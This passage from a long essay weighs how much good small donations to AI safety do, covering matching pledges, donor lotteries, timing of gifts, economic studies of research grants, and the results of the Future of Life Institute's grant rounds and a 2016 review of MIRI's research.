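The offer may still have raised money by persuading readers to give. One commenter gave $2,000 on top of a normal annual donation. Another complained that the deadline created artificial urgency, but donated anyway. If the match caused those gifts, the backers had the leverage, not the readers, because the backers' offer drew in the readers' money.

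The Survival and Flourishing Fund's matching pledges, which began in 2025, have stricter terms. Each group chooses a matching rate and a deadline. At a rate of 1, Tallinn adds a dollar for each outside dollar, and at 0.25 he adds 25 cents. If the group raises too little to claim the full pledge, he keeps the rest of it. The fund checks receipts and pays out quarterly, but only if a group has earned at least $10,000 in matching money that quarter. At a rate of 1, a $5,000 gift to a tiny group therefore brings in no matching money unless other people give another $5,000 in the same quarter. Donors may also have to document their gifts. AI Safety Camp, which had $50,000 of its match left to claim by March 2026, asked donors to email a receipt and let the fund contact them.

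The largest pledge in 2025 went to MIRI, which advertised that the fund would match the first $1.6 million of its $6 million fundraiser, one to one, until the end of December (MIRI, 2025). At one point it looked as if MIRI might lose more than $1 million of the match, but many donors gave in the last few days, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser*. Individuals gave $1,802,437, and the match brought the total to $3,409,437.

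The match was therefore worth $1,607,000, and individuals gave $195,437 more than MIRI needed to claim it. If all those gifts qualified, MIRI would still have received the full match without any one person's $5,000 gift. Donors could not have known this in mid-December, so a fair estimate at the time would have included some chance that such a gift would bring in matching money.

For a gift of g dollars and a matching rate of m, the value is:

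$$g\,\big[1 + p\,m\,(1-a)\big]$$

The chance that the gift really unlocks matching money is p. The value of the matcher's next-best use of a dollar is a, counting a dollar at the matched group as 1. For a $5,000 gift at a rate of 1:

| What the matcher would otherwise do with the money | Value if the gift certainly unlocks the match | Value if there is a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it and never give it away | $10,000 | $7,500 |
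| Give it to something half as good | $7,500 | $6,250 |
| Give it to something equally good | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Give it to something a fifth better | $4,000 | $4,500 |

The word "double" is accurate only for the top row, and Tallinn doesn't belong there. He gives away tens of millions of dollars a year, so any matching money MIRI didn't claim would probably have gone to another project he liked. The match mainly lets outside donors choose where some of his money goes, which is valuable if they choose well.

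### Counting the same dollars twice

*Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*, from Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, describes how the fund's algorithm favours groups that ask for a match. For each group, the algorithm computes a "leverage multiplier", which is the expected value of the pledge together with the outside money attributed to it, divided by the value of the same grant without a match. In the simplest case, a $100,000 pledge that brings in $100,000 of outside money has a multiplier of 2.

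That multiplier is too high if some of the outside money was coming anyway. The fund matches gifts that were promised before the announcement but paid after it, and gifts from people who have never heard of the match. If $60,000 of the $100,000 would have arrived regardless, the pledge attracted only $40,000, and the true multiplier is 1.4.

The fund can say that its $100,000 produced $200,000 for the group. The outside donors, who also gave $100,000, can say the same. The two claims add up to $400,000, but the group received $200,000.

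Both claims can be true. If each side would give only when the other did, removing either one would cost the group the whole $200,000. But adding the two effects together would count the same money twice. Anyone judging the whole arrangement should count the $200,000 once and then, if they want to share out the credit, divide it. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages what each side adds over every order in which they could have joined. Here the first side to join adds nothing and the second adds $200,000, so each gets credit for $100,000.

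It also matters what the group would have received without asking for a match. One guess is that the fund would have given MIRI less, but not a lot less. If so, MIRI would have received most of the grant anyway, and the match made that money depend on other donors. Their gifts could then bring MIRI more money from the fund, but only because Tallinn had first agreed to withhold it unless they gave.

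### Benjamin Todd and his critics

In 2021 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruism. He disagreed with people who concluded that small donations no longer mattered. He argued that the good done by the next dollar depends on which projects are still unfunded, and that good projects can remain unfunded even when plenty of money is available.

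Todd's main example was the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which had recently received $11 million from Open Philanthropy. If somebody gives the centre another $1,000, either it has $1,000 more to spend or Open Philanthropy gives it $1,000 less and can fund something else. Todd argued that both outcomes do about as much good as the last $1,000 Open Philanthropy gives, so a small donor could match a professional foundation without doing any research.

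A "red-team" reply, written to find the weak points in Todd's case, questioned what happens to the freed $1,000. A foundation with a fixed annual budget would spend it on another group. But a foundation would keep it if it already funds everything above a certain standard, or every good project its staff have time to examine. By Todd's own estimate, effective altruist donors were giving away only about 1% of their capital each year, which suggests they weren't short of money.

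The reply also raised the awkward questions of why small donors should think a project is any good if Open Philanthropy hasn't funded it, and why the project needs more money if Open Philanthropy has.

Todd answered that a foundation's standard for what to fund changes with the amount of money available. Suppose the first $1 billion spent on a problem does $1,000 worth of good per dollar, the next $10 billion does $100 worth, and the $100 billion after that does $10 worth. Donors with $10 billion can fund all of the best work and most of the next tier. If small donors add $1 million, it does $100 worth of good per dollar, which is less than the $190 average for the original $10 billion but the same as the last dollar the large donors spend. If a second billionaire adds $10 billion instead, the new money does an average of only $19 worth of good per dollar.

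This model assumes that somebody eventually spends the money. Todd expected Open Philanthropy to give more each year as it hired staff and found better projects, so a freed dollar might go unspent for several years. One critic thought waiting made little sense for AI, since private spending on AI research had grown by 27% a year since 2015 and safety research would not soon become ten times easier.

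Critics also doubted that the value of extra money declines gradually. A research group that spends nearly everything on salaries may have already hired everyone worth hiring, in which case adding 1% to its budget buys almost nothing. Todd thought an organization could nearly always find a use for 1% more. That is easier to believe of MIRI, where 1% of 2024 expenses was about $65,000, than of a group with three employees.

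The two sides disagreed less than it seemed, since both thought that many people could do more good by starting or joining a project than by earning money to donate. *The value of small donations from a longtermist perspective* also treats the two positions as compatible, because giving may have become less valuable relative to some careers even though the field still needs more funding.

FTX's collapse a year later supported Todd's suggestion that small donors could act as insurance against the loss of large ones. But the critic's description of an understaffed foundation fits AI safety in 2023 fairly well, since Cotra said then that her teams could not evaluate every plausible grant. If a small donor's gift had saved Open Philanthropy $1,000 that year, the foundation would probably have spent the money later, and the gift would have been worth as much as that later spending.

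### Where small donors might have an advantage

A small donor who finds something large donors can't or won't fund doesn't have to worry about displacement. *A case for donating to AI risk reduction* (tlevin, 2024) lists several possibilities. The writer worked on AI policy grants at Open Philanthropy, so he was well placed to know. He was writing in a personal capacity, though, and mentions that several senior colleagues had argued with him about it.

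Small donors can contribute local knowledge. People who work in AI safety hear about projects before foundations do, and can often judge them better than an ordinary donor. A researcher may know that a former colleague would do excellent work with three months' pay. But the researcher could also recommend the colleague to the Long-Term Future Fund without spending any money. The gift adds something only if the fund would reject the colleague, take too long, or distrust the recommendation. Friendship also makes it hard to notice that a project is failing, and even harder to stop funding it.

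Speed is a clearer advantage, since an individual can send money the same afternoon, while good projects often wait three to six months for a large funder. If the large funder eventually says yes, though, the individual can take credit only for the earlier start, not for the whole project. Regranting and speculation grants have also reduced this advantage, because they can sometimes be paid within days.

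Independence from a single funder is valuable, but small gifts do very little to increase it. Karnofsky worried that a group with one dominant donor answers to nobody else and is afraid to annoy that donor. Suppose a foundation supplies all of a group's $500,000 budget. A $5,000 gift that displaces part of the grant reduces the foundation's share to 99%. Reducing it to two thirds would take 34 such gifts. If all 34 donors copied the foundation's choices, they might stop funding the group when the foundation did.

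The difference between donors is greatest in political work. American charities that can offer tax deductions, known as 501(c)(3) organizations, may do only limited lobbying and can't support candidates. A 501(c)(4) organization can lobby without limit, but donors can't deduct their gifts. In the 2026 elections, a person could give at most $7,000 directly to a candidate for Congress, so a billionaire could give a candidate no more than a well-paid engineer.

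The lost tax deduction costs a small donor less than one might expect. From 2026, people who itemize cannot deduct the first 0.5% of their income that they give away. Someone with an income of $200,000 and a 24% tax rate who gives $5,000 to a charity can deduct $4,000, which saves $960 in tax. A $4,040 gift to a lobbying group costs that person the same, so the group needs to do about 24% more good per dollar to be the better choice.

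Fundraisers for this work point out that the AI industry spent over $100 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the largest AI safety lobbying group spent $310,000. This compares an entire industry with one organization, and it doesn't show what another dollar would achieve. Large donors also fund advocacy. Open Philanthropy gave $3 million to Americans for Responsible Innovation in 2024, and Anthropic gave $20 million to another advocacy group. Independent political committees are exempt from the limit on gifts to candidates and can take millions from one company. Small donors probably do have an advantage here, but mostly outside research, such as in paying for congressional campaigns, which may reduce the danger from AI.

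### The cost of choosing, and donor lotteries

Looking for a project that foundations have missed takes time. Suppose a donor spends 20 hours choosing where to give $5,000 and values that time at $50 an hour. The search costs $1,000. If the donor could have earned and donated that $1,000 instead, the chosen project has to do at least 20% more good per dollar than the default, such as giving to a fund, to justify the search.

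Spending 20 hours on a $5,000 grant works out to 4,000 hours per $1 million, about ten times what the S-process takes. Foundations neglect small projects for the same reason. If an employee whose time costs $100 an hour spends 20 hours on a $5,000 request, the evaluation costs 40% as much as the grant. A small donor has an advantage if they already know the project and can decide in an hour or two, but not if they start from nothing.

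A donor lottery can avoid this problem. A hundred people each put in $5,000, and one of them, drawn at random, decides where all $500,000 goes. Each has a 1% chance of directing $500,000, so on average each still directs $5,000. The winner can justify spending 100 hours on research, which is only 200 hours per $1 million, and the other 99 spend none.

Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI and philanthropy, used the donor lottery to argue that small donors can't be at a serious disadvantage. If large donors do more good per dollar, a small donor can enter the lottery for a chance to become one. This works if the winner takes deciding where to give seriously and if the best use of $500,000 does about as much good per dollar as the best use of $5,000.

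The lottery gives up some of the small donor's other advantages. A $500,000 grant is big enough for a foundation to notice and adjust to, and too big for small needs such as a friend's rent for three months. The lottery also replaces a hundred separate judgements with one. tlevin is building up a larger sum more slowly, by saving for a gift of at least $10,000 to make when he finds something that Open Philanthropy can't fund or can't fund quickly enough.

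### Giving now or later

Several people who work in AI safety argued in 2026 that donors should give soon. They expected AI company shares to bring far more money into the field, but not immediately. Most of Anthropic's employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, and new foundations will need time to hire staff. Until then, they argued, a donation competes with less money from other donors.

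The strength of this argument depends on how fast returns diminish. Suppose the field's annual spending doubles over the next two years, while a donor who waits invests $5,000 at 7% a year and ends up with about $5,720.

| How returns diminish | Amount needed in two years to equal $5,000 today |
|---|---|
| Logarithmic | $10,000 |
| Square root | About $7,070 |
| Open Philanthropy's 2021 model of GiveWell's charities | About $6,480 |
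| No diminishing returns | $5,000 |

Giving now is better in the first three rows. With logarithmic returns, it is better if spending grows by more than about 14% in two years, and that much growth seems very likely.

But the table treats each year's research as separate. If what matters is the field's total spending before somebody builds a dangerous system, the donor who waits has 14% more to give. Waiting is then worse only if the money has more than about a 13% chance of arriving too late, or if early donations can achieve something that later ones can't.

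Advocates of giving now think a small donation can affect how larger donors spend their money. Researchers need training before they are useful, and a new group needs a record before a large foundation will consider funding it. The new foundations will at first choose mostly from groups that already exist, so whoever pays for a group's first year may influence where millions of dollars go later. This is plausible, but as with matching donations, more than one donor can claim credit for the same money. A donor who supplied 1% of a group's first budget can't claim credit for the $5 million that arrives afterwards, particularly if someone else would have supplied that 1%.

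A small donation can also displace a large funder's money, which complicates the choice further. If a donor gives $5,000 today and a foundation responds by holding back $5,000 of its own until 2029, the donor has in effect given in 2029. Donors who want their money to have an immediate effect therefore have to find projects that no large funder would have supported this year.

Small donors may also have reason to hold some money back. A donor who waits will know more about which research is useful and which promised fortunes have reached charities. In December 2022, researchers who had left their jobs relying on an FTX grant suddenly needed a few months' pay. A donor who had kept $5,000 in savings instead of giving everything away that spring, when the field seemed to have more money than it could spend, could have provided some of it.

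## What grants change in other sciences

A grant of a few months' pay is useful only if it changes what a researcher goes on to do. Economists have studied this effect most closely in medicine, where public agencies have decades of records on the scientists they funded and those they turned down.

### Why a list of successful grantees proves little

Funders try to pick people who will do good work. If they choose well, the winners would have done better than the losers even without the grants, so comparing the two groups overstates what the grants did. Suppose winners publish 15 papers over the next five years and losers publish 10. If the winners would have published 14 without the grant, it produced only one of the five extra papers. The other four came from the talent, reputation or better laboratory that reviewers had noticed when they chose the winners.

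The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, awards grants in a way that allows a fairer comparison. Reviewers score each application, and the agency generally funds the best ones down to a cut-off that depends on its budget. Applications just above the cut-off are hardly better than those just below it, so if the applicants just above it do better afterwards, the grant is probably the reason. Economists call this kind of comparison a regression discontinuity design.

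The line is not perfectly sharp, because some applications below it get funded and some above it don't. Suppose that crossing it raises the chance of a grant from 10% to 90%, and raises average output by 0.8 papers. The line changed the outcome for only 80% of applicants, so the effect of a grant is:

$$\frac{0.8}{0.9 - 0.1} = 1 \text{ paper}$$

This method provides no evidence about applicants far above the line. That is only a small drawback for a donor considering adding money, because a slightly larger budget would reach the people near the line.

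### One more paper for $1.7 million

*The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) examined every application for a standard NIH research grant from 1980 to 2000. Winning a grant, worth about $1.7 million, led to only one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. This implies that the scientists would have published about 14 papers in that time without the grant.

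Jacob and Lefgren's explanation is that scientists who lose an NIH grant find money elsewhere. If so, an extra paper costs less than $1.7 million. For example, if the typical unsuccessful applicant raised $1.2 million from other sources (an invented figure), winning added only $500,000, and that was the cost of the extra paper.

When a scientist who was rejected for one grant wins another from a different agency, a third scientist goes without that money. A comparison of winners and losers doesn't count the third scientist's lost work, so it can show almost no effect of one grant even if the total amount of money matters a great deal.

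Comparing whole research areas avoids part of this problem. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues compared areas that received different amounts of money because of rigid NIH rules, for reasons unrelated to the areas' promise. The extra public money led drug and biotechnology companies to file more patents. More patents don't necessarily mean more cures, but the result is compatible with Jacob and Lefgren's, because more money can help a field even when it makes little difference which of two similar applicants gets a particular grant.

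### Young scientists just above and below the line

A first grant might matter more than a later one, because a young scientist has fewer alternatives. In *Early-career setback and future career impact*, Wang, Jones and Wang (2019) compared 561 scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant with 623 who narrowly missed one, using a sample from 1990 to 2005. All of them had first applied to the NIH within the previous three years. The two groups looked the same beforehand on eleven measures, including past publications and the standing of their institutions.

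The winners received an average of $1.3 million over five years. The near misses who stayed in the NIH system still published about as many papers over the next ten years, and their papers had more influence. In the first five years, 16.1% of the near misses' papers reached the top 5% of their field by citations, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers.

A near miss raised a scientist's chance of disappearing from the NIH system for good by about 12.6 percentage points. The near misses who stayed may have done better because the weaker scientists had left. To test whether this fully explained the difference, Wang and his co-authors removed winners with poor records until both groups had shrunk by the same proportion. The near misses still did better. The researchers concluded that the setback itself had probably improved the people who persevered, although their strictest estimates are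 only just statistically significant.

That conclusion is encouraging for someone who has just lost a grant, but it applies only to people who stayed. A funder should also care about those who left. Suppose 90 of every 100 winners and 78 of every 100 near misses stay, and each person who stays publishes ten papers. At the rates above, the winners produce about 120 highly cited papers and the near misses about 126. If only 60 winners and 48 near misses stay, the totals are about 80 and 77. The groups are close in both cases, which is a disappointing return on the winners' grants.

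However, the funding gap was smaller than the grants suggest. Near misses received on average only $0.29 million less from the NIH over the first five years than winners did, so many of them presumably won a grant at a later attempt. They did not raise more than the winners from other funders. The replacement money for these young scientists seems to have come mainly from the NIH itself, which differs slightly from Jacob and Lefgren's explanation that scientists turned elsewhere.

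In *The Matthew effect in science funding* (2018), Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt compared young Dutch scientists just above and just below the cutoff for an early-career grant. Over the next eight years, the winners received more than twice as much research money as the losers, partly because the losers stopped competing for other grants.

*Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (Stavropoulou and Viney, 2026) followed 814 people who reached the last stage of competitions run by Britain's Medical Research Council between 2006 and 2016, about half of whom won. Here too, winning substantially raised their later research income. It had no detectable effect overall on how much they published or how often others cited them.

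Stavropoulou and Viney weighted applicants, rather than using a cut-off, so that winners and losers matched on age, past funding, publications and several other characteristics. Weighting can't correct for things the panel saw that aren't in the data, such as the quality of the proposal. They also excluded 45 rejected applicants who had won a similar award elsewhere. Removing some of the strongest losers should make winning look more valuable, yet they still found no overall gain in publications.

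Women who won did receive more citations than women who lost, while the men showed no significant difference. Judging from the published standard errors, the gap between the sexes is borderline significant, so it could be partly chance. One possible cause is the award's protected time and maternity policies, which women praised in interviews. Fourteen of the 24 women interviewed had taken maternity leave during their award. If these conditions explain the gap, they mattered at least as much as the amount of the award.

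In both the Netherlands and Britain, researchers who won grants early went on to attract more funding than similar applicants who were turned down. The British winners did so without publishing more, which is another reason not to treat a second funder's grant as proof that the first grant worked.

Applying for a grant may help even scientists who don't win one. In *The important thing is not to win, it is to take part* (2019), Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin studied a Swiss programme for collaborative research. Whether or not they won funding, applicants went on to publish more than comparable scientists who had not applied. Preparing a proposal can give scientists a plan and new collaborators. But people tend to apply when they already have a promising idea, so they would probably have published some of those papers anyway.

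### The price of a new subject

Donors to AI safety usually want to draw capable people into a subject they would otherwise have ignored, as well as to produce more papers. The closest test of whether money can do this comes from the NIH, which sometimes sets aside roughly $2 million to $3 million for research on a narrow topic, such as treatments for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children, and asks scientists to apply.

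*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses 453 of these calls, from 2006 to 2009, to estimate how much money it takes to get scientists to change what they study. Myers knew how much each call offered, how close it was to each scientist's earlier work, and who had applied. A scientist who passes up a generous call slightly outside their subject is in effect turning down money to avoid changing direction, so Myers could use many such choices to work out how much money would make up for a given change.

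Myers estimated in *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), a summary written before the final version of his paper came out, that getting a scientist to change their research by 30% would cost roughly $4 million, more than the NIH awards under any of its common grants. In an earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), he wrote that even a "qualitatively small" change required four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year. The final paper's abstract calls the amount substantial but gives no figure, so $4 million is best read as a rough guide.

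These sums are expected values, which makes the funding calls look even less attractive. A scientist with a one-in-five chance of winning $3 million has an expected award of only $600,000.

Scientists cared much more about how well a funding call fitted their work than about how much it paid. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the closest 1% of scientists to a topic had roughly 100 times as much effect on the decision to apply as being at the 80th percentile. Most applicants would therefore have had to change their research relatively little.

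Winning a grant did temporarily change what scientists worked on. Myers could measure this because one NIH panel judges an application's science and a separate institute, such as the National Cancer Institute, pays for it. Two equally good applications can therefore have different chances if one goes to an institute with less money that year. The winners published more than the losers, and on subjects closer to the call for applications. Both effects faded after four to five years.

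Targeted funding is not necessarily wasteful. The final paper suggests that the calls attracted more productive scientists, which may more than offset the cost of getting them to change direction. In the 2018 draft, the costs and benefits had looked about equal. The NIH also chose its topics deliberately, and scientists might be more or less willing to move to topics chosen for other reasons.

Myers's $4 million is 40 times the median grant that the Survival and Flourishing Fund made in 2023. Taken literally, his figure implies that median-sized grants should persuade almost no established scientists to move into AI safety. But a biomedical scientist may have spent decades building a laboratory with specialized staff and equipment, while a machine learning researcher can often change subject with a salary and some computing time. A student has even less to give up. Myers also said he knew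 of no grant whose purpose was simply to let a scientist change focus. Coefficient Giving's support for people moving into AI safety is close to what he had in mind, and might work better than a call for proposals.

His results still suggest that small grants mostly reach people who were already interested. A $40,000 grant might let somebody who has wanted to work on AI safety for years leave a job they couldn't otherwise afford to give up.

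### Giving good scientists more freedom

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private philanthropy, funds research in almost the opposite way to a targeted call. It funds people for longer than ordinary NIH grants do, lets them change their plans, and tolerates early failure. The NIH grants last three to five years, have more specific aims, and stop immediately if the agency does not renew them.

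In *Incentives and Creativity* (2009), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared the two systems by tracking the work of 73 life scientists through 2006. The institute had chosen these scientists between 1993 and 1995. Because they were already distinguished, the researchers compared them with two other distinguished groups: 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won early-career prizes, and 92 holders of a special NIH award for highly promising projects. The researchers weighted the groups to make them more alike, then compared how each group's work changed over time.

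The Hughes scientists produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate than the others. They also started using new keywords to describe their research, a sign that they were exploring new subjects. Nintil, a blog on science and technology, calls the reported effect huge and "perhaps too good to be true", and notes that Azoulay himself is unsure whether the model would work on a larger scale. The institute may also have spotted promise that prizes and publication records don't capture, and there was no cut-off that could rule this out.

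If the result is right, the Hughes money led scientists to change direction, which Myers found to be expensive. But the Hughes scientists chose their new directions themselves, so a donor who gave a brilliant computer scientist seven years of freedom might get excellent research on something unrelated to safety. Long, flexible grants are better suited to people who have already shown that they care about AI safety. These people also lose the most time to short grants and repeated applications.

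### Many small grants or a few large ones

Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, asked whether larger grants give better value. They took 374 Canadian university researchers in animal biology, chemistry, and ecology and evolution, all with grants from the same federal council, and related four years of funding to the papers that followed. In their model, a researcher's impact I depends on funding F like this:

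$$I = aF^{b}$$

If b is below 1, returns diminish, and two researchers with half the money each would achieve more in total than one with all of it. The estimated values of b imply the following gains from doubling a grant:

| Measure of impact | Animal biology | Chemistry | Ecology and evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 32% | 79% | 31% |
| Citations | 69% | 120% | 66% |
| Citations to the most cited paper | 48% | 73% | 49% |
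| Number of very highly cited papers | 16% | 16% | 35% |

Fortin and Currie concluded that councils should spread their money more widely. They calculated that two small grants yielded 20% more high-impact papers than one large grant. The evidence for citations is weaker than this suggests, because none of the three estimates differs significantly from constant returns. Funding also explained at most 28% of the variation between researchers on any measure, so the size of a grant poorly predicted what a particular researcher would achieve.

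The study shows a correlation, which may not be causal. Some of the larger grants probably went to people whose work cost more. Comparing the same researchers over time reduces this problem, and those whose grants grew did not, on average, publish more afterwards. Size may also matter differently for groups than for individuals. *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants*, a 2016 paper, reports that research groups seem to need about five to eight members to work well, and that there is no conclusive evidence that growing beyond that makes them more productive.

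Some scientists manage on very small grants. On Experiment.com, where the public pays for research directly, the median funded project received $3,500, according to *Crowdfunding science*. But the Canadian grants paid for supplies, students and fieldwork, and the researchers held university posts. A professor whose grant is halved can support fewer students, while an independent AI safety researcher who lives on a grant may return to a software job if it is halved. Small grants are therefore most likely to be good value for people whose salary someone else already pays.

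### Researchers with no other funder

A rejected biomedical scientist can usually apply to the NIH again, and may have a university job in the meantime. An independent AI safety researcher may have neither a second chance at funding nor a university job. Suppose a researcher writes four good papers with funding and none without it. If 80% of rejected applicants find other money, a grant adds an average of 0.8 papers. If only 20% do, it adds 3.2, four times as many.

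The NIH studies can't show how large this effect is, because the rejected applicants had too many other options. In *Saving Soviet Science*, Ganguli (2017) studied a case where those options had largely disappeared. After the Soviet Union broke up, the financier George Soros paid for emergency grants of about $500 each to more than 28,000 scientists, whose salaries had collapsed. Ganguli compared people on either side of the programme's eligibility cut-off. Near the cut-off, the grants more than doubled publications and kept more people in science.

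This is the most encouraging result for small donors in any of these studies, and it came from private philanthropy. However, $500 was a large sum to a Russian scientist in 1993. It would pay for perhaps a couple of days of a researcher's time in Berkeley. The recipients were also trained scientists who only needed to continue their research, whereas many applicants for AI safety grants are just starting out. And an AI safety researcher who fails to get a grant today might get a job at an AI company, possibly doing similar work for more money.

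An AI safety fund could run its own version of these studies by following the people it narrowly accepted and the people it narrowly rejected. How many it would need depends on the size of the effect. A standard rule of thumb for the number in each group is:

$$n \approx 16 \left(\frac{s}{d}\right)^2$$

Here s is how much output varies between researchers, and d is the difference the Long-Term Future Fund hopes to detect. If output varies by about as much as its average, detecting a 7% gain, like Jacob and Lefgren's, would take about 3,300 people in each group. That is far more than the fund could find, since it makes 100 to 200 grants a year. Detecting a doubling, like Ganguli's, would take about 16 people in each group.

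## What three funded efforts in AI safety produced

Three AI safety funding efforts are documented well enough to trace the money at least part of the way to its results, though AI safety funders have published no data comparable to the NIH's decades of data on the applicants it funded and rejected. The Future of Life Institute gave Musk's money mostly to university researchers, MIRI spent two decades of donations largely on its own staff, and the Long-Term Future Fund made small grants to individuals.

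### The Future of Life Institute's first round

Musk announced his $10 million gift soon after the institute's January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. The institute set aside $6 million for a first round of grants. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) reports that nearly 300 applicants sent proposals and 37 teams won grants, or about one in eight. The winners included three groups studying how AI systems could learn what people want by observing them, a Stanford project on the economic effects of AI, and a new Oxford-Cambridge centre for AI policy.

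Open Philanthropy followed the round closely because it was willing to add money if good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. A staff member read the first-round applications with help from Dario Amodei, an AI researcher who later co-founded Anthropic. Open Philanthropy then contributed $1,186,000, which brought the total to about $7.2 million, an average of $194,000 for each of the 37 projects. Its contribution would cover about six projects at that average.

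According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), Open Philanthropy thought it very unlikely that the round would have funded the extra projects without its grant, because Musk's contribution was capped at $6 million.

The institute also had to spend Musk's money evenly, at $2 million a year for three years, which made short projects hard to fund. If the panel spent $1 million on one-year projects in the first year, it would have only $1 million left that year for three-year projects. Those projects would use another $1 million in each of the next two years, leaving $1 million unspent each year, so the round would spend only $4 million of its $6 million. If Open Philanthropy paid for the one-year projects instead, all of Musk's money could go to three-year projects and the round would spend $7 million, so Open Philanthropy's $1 million would add $3 million of research.

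The example overstates Open Philanthropy's leverage because the idle $2 million could have gone into a later round. Open Philanthropy also reduced the problem at no cost by suggesting that some applicants spread their one- or two-year projects over a longer period, and many agreed.

Open Philanthropy was much less sure that the extra projects would otherwise have gone unfunded. It thought some of the winners would probably have found other funding, but doubted that most would. If half of the six had gone ahead anyway, each additional project cost about $395,000 instead of $198,000. The other funders would then have had some money left over, and if they spent it equally well, the true cost lies between those figures.

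This possibility did not worry Open Philanthropy much, because it also wanted the first formal grant competition in AI safety to go well. It feared that talented academics would lose interest in the subject if the institute rejected their good proposals. That is a sensible reason for the grant, but it makes the grant harder to judge, because counting papers doesn't measure whether academics stayed interested.

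The competition's budget limits may also have discouraged good researchers. The institute told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and it limited overheads (the share that a university keeps for buildings and administration) to 15%. Several applicants told Open Philanthropy that they were thinking of withdrawing because the likely grant hardly justified the effort. They stayed, but some applicants from leading institutions with strong proposals dropped out between the two stages. Open Philanthropy suspected that this was partly because of the pressure on budgets, but it never had the chance to ask them.

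GiveWell adds that deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the winners, perhaps for the same reason. This now looks like a serious omission, because today's most advanced systems use deep learning. A few larger grants to people who understood it might have achieved more than several of the smaller projects.

Open Philanthropy was very pleased with the winners, but it wasn't a detached judge. Daniel Dewey, who helped run the round, was a friend and former colleague of one of the people who decided on the grant. The head of MIRI, which submitted two proposals, shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties. It was also at least willing to criticize people it knew, reporting that the institute's early estimate had led it to expect significantly more very strong proposals than it found.

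### What the 2015 grants produced

Three years later Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the institute, said that the first round had "supported over 40 papers". Conn (2018) quotes her in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*, which announced the second round. That is a little over one paper per project, at no more than $180,000 per paper.

That is not many papers for three years, since the NIH applicants in Jacob and Lefgren's study would have published about 14 in five years without winning a grant. But those scientists ran whole laboratories, while many of the institute's grants probably paid for a fraction of one professor's time. "Supported" also has no fixed meaning. A professor may thank a funder for a paper that a student would have written anyway, and a project that changes how a laboratory's researchers think may not be counted.

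Some of the grantees became central to the field. Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center. But both men cared about AI safety before the grants. Christiano was advising Open Philanthropy on the subject by 2016 and had already collaborated with MIRI. Their later careers show that the panel could recognize promising people, but not that the grants caused their success, especially since Open Philanthropy later gave Russell's center far more than any project in the 2015 round received.

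Grantees had to report to the institute once a year. Open Philanthropy intended to discuss these reports with the institute, track publications and conference talks, and write publicly about the projects' progress. In April 2024, Open Philanthropy's page on the grant, where a donor would look first, still had no such account, though one may exist elsewhere.

Open Philanthropy was unusually well placed to find out what its money had changed. At the final meeting in June 2015, its staff focused on the proposals whose funding depended on how much it gave. It could have followed those projects and the best rejected proposals for three years, as in the NIH cut-off studies. With only a handful of projects in each group, it could not have detected a small difference in output, but calling each unsuccessful applicant would have shown how many had found other money and how many had dropped the subject.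 Open Philanthropy could not share the rejected proposals publicly, but it could have published the totals without naming anyone.

### The 2018 round

In July 2018, the institute gave another $2 million of Musk's money to ten projects, in grants of $78,289 to $276,000. This round focused on artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that can do most things people can. The two largest grants went to Allan Dafoe's Governance of AI Programme and to Marcus Hutter, a theorist in Australia who studies how to control an idealized, all-purpose AI.

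Two of the ten recipients, Owain Evans at Oxford and Stefano Ermon at Stanford, had also won grants in 2015. The panel may have been rewarding good work, or it may have preferred people it knew. Conn doesn't report the number or quality of the other applications, which would help distinguish these explanations.

Dafoe's programme grew into the Center for the Governance of AI, which was still receiving grants from Tallinn's fund in 2023. The 2018 grant came early enough to matter, but it paid only part of the programme's costs. To estimate its effect, one would need to know what Dafoe would have cut without the $276,000. Funders could ask applicants that question on the application form, and the answers would be more informative if applicants gave them before knowing the result.

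### The 2016 review of MIRI's research

MIRI has been funded for much longer, and outsiders have examined its research more thoroughly. By 2015 it was spending $1.65 million a year, mostly on a mathematical programme called Agent Foundations, which studied how an ideal reasoner should think and make decisions. One problem was how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. For example, somebody who hasn't calculated the billionth digit of pi should probably give it a 10% chance of being 7, even though the answer is fixed. MIRI wanted a general theory of such judgements because a highly capable AI would have to make them too.

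In 2016, four years after Karnofsky publicly criticised MIRI, Open Philanthropy set up an elaborate review before deciding how much to give the institute. MIRI chose five of its best recent results, favouring those by newer staff, as Open Philanthropy had asked. Four technical advisers (Christiano, Amodei, Jacob Steinhardt and Christopher Olah) divided up the four written papers so that two of them read each one, and seven computer science professors and a graduate student provided outside reviews. Dewey, by then on Open Philanthropy's staff, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research programme. Everyone except the outside reviewers then met for a day.

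Most of the reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The exception was a paper that its outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written. Together, the results seemed comparable to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

That much work would cost between $100,000 and $300,000 at the $100,000 a year used for a graduate student in the 2011 LessWrong model. MIRI spent roughly $2.5 million, about 8 to 25 times as much, over the 18 months in which it produced the five results. The comparison is harsh, since those results were not everything MIRI did and some of its best-known researchers were under-represented. Even so, a donor paying mainly for mathematics should have found it alarming.

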